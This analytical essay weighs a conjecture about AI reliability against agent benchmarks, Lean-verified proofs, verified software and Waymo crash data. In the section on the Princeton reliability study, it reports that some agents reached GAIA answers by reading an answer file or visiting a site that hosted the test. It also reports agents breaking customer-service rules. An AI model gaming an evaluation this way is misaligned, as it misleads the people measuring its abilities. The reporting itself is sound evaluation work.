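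Vendrow and colleagues also used the remaining errors to look for similar ones. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated correctly that 4,422 pupils exactly fill 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. When the researchers generated more problems of this type, the model made the same mistake 20% of the time if the correct answer was a prime number. It had got only 5 of 274 problems wrong on the cleaned set of ordinary school word problems. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

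A model with a low average error rate can therefore still do badly on a particular group of inputs. Scaling might fix this weakness, but someone has to test for it specifically, because a random sample of questions may include few or no inputs from that group.

### Running the same task repeatedly

Much recent testing concerns agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser so that they can carry out tasks in several steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate how often an agent succeeds from how it behaves when it succeeds or fails. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering:

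- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the researchers rephrase the instructions, change the format of the data or make the tools fail.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm could result.

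The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to late 2025. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rephrasings of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

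They concluded that 18 months of development had steadily raised accuracy but improved reliability only a little. The final version of the paper adds newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects two problems.

One concerned the score for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its runs of a task, the corrected score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The preprint's formula had given 0 to every mixed result, so its score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. In *New Paper*, their summary of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put that score between 30% and 75%, depending on the model.

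The other problem was that agents could find the correct GAIA answers. The answers were in a file the agents could read, and in many cases an agent went directly to a website that hosted a copy of the test. The researchers blocked access to both.

### How each dimension moved

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, gives corrected results for 15 agents, averaged over the two sets of tasks. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

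| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability (mean of the three scores above) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Reliability rose much less than accuracy on this scale, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Robustness was already 0.92 for the weakest agent and had little room to improve. The gap is smaller when improvement is measured as the reduction in each score's shortfall from perfect. The most accurate agent failed 76% less often than the least accurate one, and its reliability shortfall was 52% smaller.

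Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability, and part of that rise follows automatically from higher accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reported 100% confidence on every task and succeeded on 80% of them would score 0.80. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, so its confidence ratings were hardly more useful than reporting 100% confidence every time.

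A separate measure, discrimination, supports this reading. It gives the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The least accurate agent scored 0.57 and the most accurate 0.54, while some others scored higher, up to 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination in newer models had mostly worsened on GAIA but generally improved on τ-bench.

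This limits how far abstention can help. On GAIA, most agents could raise their accuracy modestly by declining the tasks they were least confident about. On τ-bench, doing so helped most agents no more than declining tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat better.

Consistency improved least, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same developer. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more from run to run. The measure may also explain part of this pattern, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, for example, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the tasks, and its outcome consistency of 0.84 equalled the highest of any agent. The lowest consistency scores, about 0.6, belonged to agents that solved between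 a third and two-thirds of the tasks.

Most agents were almost perfectly robust to failing tools. They were less robust to rephrasing, and the most accurate agent kept about 90% of its accuracy when the wording changed (a score of 0.90). Newer agents also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that scaling alone will not solve the problem, but their data show only that it has not done so yet. The study covers two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and the choice of measures involves judgement, as they acknowledge. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold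 reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

### Open-ended and structured tasks

The comparison between GAIA and τ-bench comes closest to testing the idea behind the conjecture, because the same agents worked in a more open setting and a more closed one. Agents use the web on GAIA, while on τ-bench they have a fixed database and a limited set of actions. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, and an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench.

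This fits the view that open-ended work is harder to do reliably. It is weak evidence for a law, because the two sets also differ in difficulty, subject and length, and because some scores point the other way, such as agents' confidence ratings, which were better calibrated on GAIA. A better experiment would keep the tasks the same and widen the range of inputs in steps. For example, it could measure an agent's error rate on the same questions with access to a small database, then a library, then the whole web. If breadth itself caused errors, the rate would rise at each step. But it might fall, because a wider search can find information that the database lacks.

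### Failures that cluster

Repeated runs also show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated on particular ones. This matters because certainty, C(M), depends on the error probability for each input.

*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, published by Toloka, reports results for 18 models on routine business tasks. Toloka sells data for training AI models, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs. If its chance of success were the same on every task, that result would imply a success rate of about 88% on a single run. But it scored only about 60% even by the most generous measure.

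GPT-5.5's failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks. It solved about half of the tasks in every run, and at most about one in six runs on the others can have succeeded. So its certainty on this set of tasks was at most about 0.17, far below its average success rate.

Clustered failures are easier to manage than scattered ones if someone can identify the difficult tasks in advance and give them to people. An agent could do this itself if it could tell which tasks it was likely to fail, but agents like those in the Princeton study often can't.

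### The average and the hardest input

Tests like these estimate how often a system fails on inputs of a certain kind. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true error rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For small samples, the exact limit is slightly lower.

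| Inputs tested without a failure | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 26 (the τ-bench tasks) | 11% |
| 165 (the GAIA tasks) | 1.8% |
| 3,000 (the platinum questions) | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Running the same 26 tasks five times each gives 130 results but still only 26 independent inputs. An agent with a perfect score on τ-bench could still fail one in ten airline requests of the same kind.

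Rabanser and colleagues argue that an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. Demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would take about 300,000 inputs without a failure, far more than any of these studies used, so a system could be that reliable long before anyone had shown it.

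The rule applies only to later inputs from the same source as the test inputs, so its limit no longer holds if users start asking about new subjects or if someone looks for questions that cause mistakes. The rule also gives no information about the hardest input, so a model's average accuracy could rise from 60% to 99.9% while its certainty stayed at 0.

The worst case matters most when an attacker can search for it or when one failure would do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score for this reason. In their view, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% should not score highly. Their tests use natural variation and ordinary faults, not deliberate attacks, so they do not measure the worst case.

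### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Floridi advises us to be suspicious of any system that appears to combine broad, human-level competence with near-perfect accuracy. Two results from September 2026 test this advice on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments that resemble video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. In an April 2026 revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best score of any leading model at 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports two scores for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations and moves between the model and the game. It scored 99.9% with a harness that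 used OpenAI's context-management features, which control what information the model keeps in view as it plays.

The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The higher figure is also valid, but it measures a different system, the model together with OpenAI's software. Floridi's definitions apply to a complete system that turns inputs into outputs, so each combination of model and software has its own certainty. The 37-point gap also means that improving the software around a model can remove many errors without further training.

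The result shows that Astra can learn the rules of unfamiliar games, which is a general skill. But the range of situations is narrow, because every environment has the same kind of display and a small set of moves. Floridi's suggestion that the tasks may be narrower than they look is reasonable here. The percentage is also not a simple success rate, because the score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people.

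Astra does much worse on professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long tasks from 55 branches of industry. Astra passed 42.6% of them, and the best model passed 45.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

### GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, introduced the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best model at the time solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of a wider update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then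 solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

The best score on the tier rose from about 5% to 97.6% in little more than a year, which is strong evidence that average error can fall quickly on very hard tasks. But the tier has only 43 problems, so the score is weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. If those problems were a random sample of similar ones, a single miss would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

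The test's scope is narrow in the ordinary sense, since it covers one subject and every question has a definite answer. The corrections also show how much a measured error rate depends on the specification, Spec(x). When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, and improving the system will not fix that.

Floridi's advice is useful for both tests, as long as the suspicion is about what the score means and not whether the system achieved it. Neither test establishes broad competence or measures the worst case. A system may also have seen the answers, as some agents did on GAIA, and the advice leaves out this reason for caution. A tester can check for this by writing new problems and keeping the answers from the system, and can then measure its error rate on them without knowing anything about k.

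## What systems in use show: proof checkers and driverless cars

Floridi thinks an AI system that was both essentially perfect and broadly competent would refute his conjecture. Two kinds of system already in use come closest. In mathematics, developers pair a language model with a proof checker, so users receive only proofs that have passed the check. Driverless taxis cope with ordinary city traffic and have few serious crashes, although nobody has proved them safe.

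### Coq and AlphaCode

Floridi illustrates the trade-off with two programs, Coq and AlphaCode. Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant. Its user writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and Coq checks every step of the proof. The program is then certain to meet the specification, but the user has to work entirely in a strict formal language. AlphaCode, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, is a neural network that writes solutions to coding competition problems stated in English. It can attempt unfamiliar problems in several programming languages, but nothing guarantees that its programs work, so someone has to test or read them.

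Floridi presents Coq as narrow and certain, and AlphaCode as broad and uncertain. However, AlphaCode writes solutions while Coq checks them, and a developer can connect a system that writes to one that checks. Coq is also narrow only in the form of input it accepts. Its formal language can express most known mathematics, and mathematicians have used it to verify the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ.

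### How a checker filters a model's answers

Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. In Lean, a proof of the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a small function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small trusted program at its core, checks that the function returns what the statement requires. If the function returned the two proofs in their original order, the kernel would reject it.

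A language model and Lean work together as follows:

1. A person or a model writes the question as a formal statement.
2. The model proposes a proof, either all at once or step by step. The steps are short commands called tactics.
3. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof that contains every logical step.
4. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof. It must not contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.
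5. After a rejection the model tries again. If it runs out of time, the system gives no answer.

Accepted proofs can be reliable even when the model is very unreliable. Suppose that only 1% of its attempts at a theorem are valid and that attempts are independent. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, and the kernel rejects the roughly 990 failures. Extra computation therefore produces more answers without letting wrong ones through. A language model without a checker gains much less from repeated attempts, because someone still has to work out which answers are right.

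### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof this way, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). At its core, a neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how much of a proof remains. A search program uses these suggestions to explore many possible proofs.

The network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. There were far too few problems in Lean for further training, so the developers used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each of them and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Translations that changed a problem's meaning did no harm, because the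 results were still valid exercises.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is solving them. It generates simpler or more general versions of the problem, practises on those, and returns to the original. The developers measured the computation in days of work by one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip:

| Computation per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | International Olympiad | Undergraduate competition (Putnam) |
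|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with practice on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with practice on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof left the remaining problems unanswered rather than answering them incorrectly. Between the first row and the last, computation per problem rose 360,000-fold, and the share of Olympiad problems solved rose by 25 percentage points. Results also varied by subject. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

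At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Experts had translated the five problems into Lean by hand, so the result does not show whether a machine can do the translation reliably.

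### The 722 manuscripts

Systems that work with Lean have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Some have also produced new mathematics. Ken Ono, the founding mathematician of the company behind AxiomProver, told Axios that the system had in some cases produced a complete, machine-checked proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

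In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs, on problems open for at least a decade, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version might contain errors.

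OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others, as Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Lean proofs cover about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about those Lean has not checked.

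If each family corresponds to one problem and has one main result, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems, and Lean has checked results for about 4%. These rough proportions show how much coverage can fall when results must be guaranteed. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of question the system leaves unanswered.

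### Errors in translation

Lean checks the formal proof, not the article that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how far the two can differ. In one test, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the factored form gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who knew only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

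In September 2026 OpenAI announced its most famous result, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the article with the Lean code and found similar differences. One estimate in the article requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so Lean proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the method of proof differ.

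None of this shows that the theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician can therefore rely on the Lean proof to establish that the theorem is true, if its formal statement is right, but has to check any estimate reused from the article separately.

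Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this limits a method that must handle every case, so a mathematician can still establish what a particular theorem means.

### Errors in the statement

A mistake in the formal statement is more serious than a mismatch between two proofs, because Lean then certifies a proof of a different claim. Lean's conventions make such mistakes easy. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The usual rule that n − 1 is less than n is therefore false when n is 0. A translator can also include conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, since there are no such primes.

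Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement to catch errors like these. This is far less work than checking a thousand-page proof, since a statement often takes only a few lines, although the definitions behind it can be long. Even a correct statement may be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him. Lean had verified just one.

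### Does a model with a checker refute the conjecture?

Such a system has a certainty, C(M), of 1 if its inputs are formal statements, declining to answer does not count as an error, and Lean's kernel and the computer work correctly. Floridi puts k below 1, so the system violates his inequality. A pocket calculator does too, but this system is a much better counterexample because it is competent across many branches of mathematics. It counts against his claim that complete guarantees are possible only in tightly bounded worlds, unless a world that contains most of mathematics counts as tightly bounded.

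If declining does count as an error, a single statement that the system never settles makes its certainty 0. There will always be such statements, because any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. More training cannot change that, but the same limit applies to mathematicians.

The result changes again if the inputs are questions in ordinary English. The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement captures what the user meant, so the whole system carries some risk of error that no proof excludes, which fits Floridi's expectation. The boundary lies between questions that have an exact formal statement and those that don't, and a great many subjects fall on the formal side.

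### Verified software

Verified software also indicates how broad a program can be and still be proved correct. Floridi lists certified parts of operating systems among his examples of high certainty and low scope, so a defender of the conjecture can't easily exclude such programs for not being AI.

CompCert, developed by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues, translates C programs into machine instructions. A proof in Coq shows that the translation behaves as the original program allows. The proof covers every program that CompCert successfully translates and whose behaviour is well defined in C, including flight controllers, games, file compressors and programs that nobody has written yet. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them. In CompCert they found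 errors only in parts that the proof did not cover, even after about six years of processor time.

The seL4 microkernel, the central part of an operating system, has a similar proof. Its developers, led by Gerwin Klein, reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of C code correct. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. It covers any sequence of requests that other programs can make, including hostile ones, so it includes the worst case, which testing cannot reach. It assumes that the hardware works and that a small amount of unverified code is correct.

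Both programs refute the inequality, and both accept an enormous variety of inputs. But each does a single job, so neither has the wide-ranging competence that Floridi asks for. Their developers could prove them correct because someone had specified exactly what counts as a correct result. Nobody has such a specification for a system that gives legal advice or comforts a grieving person, and narrowing the range of clients would not provide one.

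The other obstacle is the amount of expert work required. Hubert and colleagues note that projects such as CompCert have typically needed a lot of it, and they hope systems like AlphaProof will reduce it. If models become good at proving programs correct, more software could have guarantees of this kind, which would increase certainty without reducing what the software does.

### The braking controller

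In the layered design that Floridi recommends for cars, a verified controller works the brakes and a neural network interprets the camera images. A simple version of the controller shows what the proof would cover. Suppose the car is travelling at speed v, takes time t to react, and can slow down at a rate b. It travels vt before the brakes act and v²/2b while they act, so its stopping distance is

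d = vt + v²/2b

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, this comes to 3 + 18.75, or about 22 metres. A controller that brakes fully whenever there is a stationary obstacle within that distance will never hit one, provided that:

- the perception system reports each obstacle before the car is within 22 metres of it;
- the reported distance is right;
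- the brakes slow the car as much as the calculation assumes.

On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only half the assumed rate. The controller would start to brake at the same point, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. If the neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, the controller will not brake for them. In both cases the controller still behaves as its developers proved it would.

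A verified component helps less in a car than in mathematics. Lean's kernel receives the statement and the whole proof, so it has the information it needs to catch the model's mistakes. The braking controller gets its information about the street only from the sensors and the software that interprets them, so it can't independently check where the pedestrians are. Designers can add radar and laser sensors, which often detect what a camera misses. If two sensors each missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million cases. But heavy rain can affect both sensors at once, so the actual rate would be higher.

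Some collisions are also unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that needs 22 metres to stop, braking alone cannot prevent an impact. Every car and every human driver has a certainty of 0 under a specification that forbids all collisions. Perfect certainty is conceivable if the specification requires only the best possible response, but someone has to define that response for every situation on the road.

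### Crash data for driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025, Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's cars with human drivers. The study covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and compared them with crash rates for human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

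| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any serious injury or death | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in junction injuries runs from 87% to 99%. The estimate for serious injuries is much less precise because there were few such crashes. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types the researchers examined. Waymo later reported on its website that, over 127 million miles up to September 2025, it had about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Those later figures have not been peer reviewed.

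One reason for caution is that the researchers work for Waymo. The study also left out motorways, and the four cities have little snow. The human rates include crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers, so a below-average rate does not mean Waymo drives better than a careful person. The researchers also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, and the size of that adjustment affects the result.

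Crash counts are also an imperfect measure of a driverless taxi's errors, because they include crashes it didn't cause, such as when another car hits it while it waits at a red light. Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers.

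There is too little data to determine how often driverless taxis kill people. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and it would have to drive farther if any deaths occurred.

An average can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some of its taxis had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. C(M) is about such errors on rare inputs, and a low crash rate does not rule them out.

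It is also harder for a driverless car than for a theorem prover to avoid errors by declining to act. A prover that gives no answer leaves the user no worse off, but a car that stops in traffic can create a new danger. A taxi that is unsure may stop or ask a member of staff for guidance. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped and blocked streets.

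Waymo's taxis fit the looser idea behind the conjecture. They work in an open setting, make some mistakes, and have no proof of safety. But they are not evidence for a law, because nothing in the crash data suggests a limit to how far further engineering could lower the crash rate. The taxis also show that a system can be considerably safer than the people it replaces without a proof of safety.

### Managed risk instead of zero error

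Floridi also argues on ethical grounds that regulators should require manageable risk instead of zero accidents. A company that implies its product is totally reliable creates a moral hazard, since users may stop watching for errors and feel no responsibility for them. He therefore wants developers to be open about the remaining uncertainty and to explain in general terms how a system works and what risks it carries, because some errors may have no single definitive explanation.

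The advice is sound, but it does not depend on the conjecture. Some collisions are physically unavoidable, so a regulator who insists on zero crashes would have to ban every car, including those with human drivers. If driverless taxis do cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, banning them would also lead to more injuries. This argument is based on crash rates and stopping distances, and it would be just as strong if perfect reliability were possible in principle.

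British law already takes this approach. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is harder to meet than the human average in Waymo's study, and harder to measure, because crash records do not show which drivers are careful.

Regulators also need to know the risk in particular situations. A regulator could limit serious injuries per million miles and also require tests with school buses, emergency vehicles and failed traffic lights. If failures cluster in one of these situations, it could order a recall even if the fleet's average remains excellent. For a component with an exact specification, such as a braking controller, the regulator could still require a proof that the component meets it, and evidence of how often the proof's assumptions fail on real roads.

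## What follows for forecasts of AI capability

Even if the Floridi conjecture were true, it would support only the claim that AI systems will always make some errors. People can easily move from that claim to the claim that AI will soon stop improving, but the conjecture would not support even the weaker claim that each improvement will require more resources than the last.

### Residual error, diminishing returns and a ceiling

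Chess programs show that errors can persist without holding back progress. No program is known to find the best move in every position, so if the specification requires the best move, even the strongest programs very probably have a certainty of 0. Yet a program beat the world champion in 1997, and later programs are far stronger. A noughts-and-crosses program, by contrast, can play perfectly and so has no room to improve.

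Diminishing returns make progress more expensive but do not stop it. If every halving of the error rate takes ten times the computation, someone with enough money can still reach any error rate above zero. A ceiling means that capability stays below some level however much anyone spends.

Floridi's wide-scope corollary concerns only whether some error remains. It has no term for cost, so models could progress from hour-long tasks to month-long ones at a steady cost while the corollary remained true. For the same reason, the disproof of the inequality is not evidence that progress will continue.

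### The constant in the Chinchilla formula

Some arguments do concern scaling directly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. It gives a model's loss, L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

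N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a 70-billion-parameter model the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the last two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so its predicted loss is about 1.94. The predicted loss cannot fall below 1.69, however large N and D become.

That constant comes from the unpredictability of text, although it looks like the irreducible error Floridi describes. When a sentence begins "My favourite colour is", several continuations are reasonable, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. A model that gave every continuation exactly the right probability would still have a loss of 1.69, just as someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't predict the next toss. The constant is not an error rate on any task, since the same model could answer every sum and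 every geography question correctly.

Its value is also uncertain, because it comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond any trained model. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got about 1.82.

The other two terms do show diminishing returns. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes about 100 times the computation and cuts the removable part of Chinchilla's loss from about 0.25 to 0.12. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a much higher figure in an interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, saying that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times the computation. His figure matches a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, in which loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of computation. That formula has no constant term, so halving the loss means halving all of it, including the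 part that is irreducible in the Chinchilla formula.

Neither formula predicts what a model will be able to do. A small fall in loss can come with a large gain on a particular task or no gain at all.

### What lower error costs

Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues made the best-known argument from cost in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They collected results from more than 1,000 papers on image recognition, translation and similar tasks, and compared each system's error with the computation it used. They later wrote that computation in image recognition had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance. Halving the error would take more than 500 times the computation, since 2⁹ is 512. They estimated that reducing the error on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to 5% would cost about $100 billion.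 They concluded that progress along those lines would soon become unaffordable unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

Thompson and colleagues were roughly right about ImageNet. The best published systems had an error of about 9% in 2022, down from 11.5% when they wrote. Part of the remaining error comes from wrong labels in the test itself, which another group estimated in 2021 at about 6% of all its labels.

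Language models kept improving because companies spent far more than before and researchers found the more efficient methods that Thompson and colleagues had asked for. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. A cost curve measured with one year's methods can therefore be badly out of date a few years later.

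The most recent evidence points to faster progress, at least at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

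Outsiders cannot check this fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, returns could be diminishing even as progress speeds up, because Anthropic is spending more.

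### Sceptics of scaling

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that larger neural networks would remain unreliable on unfamiliar problems and that developers would need to combine them with symbolic AI. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly. He recommends training systems to predict what happens in the world instead of the next word.

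Both men expect a different design to do better. The conjecture does not support that view, because it covers every design, and the conjecture's failure is not evidence against the view.

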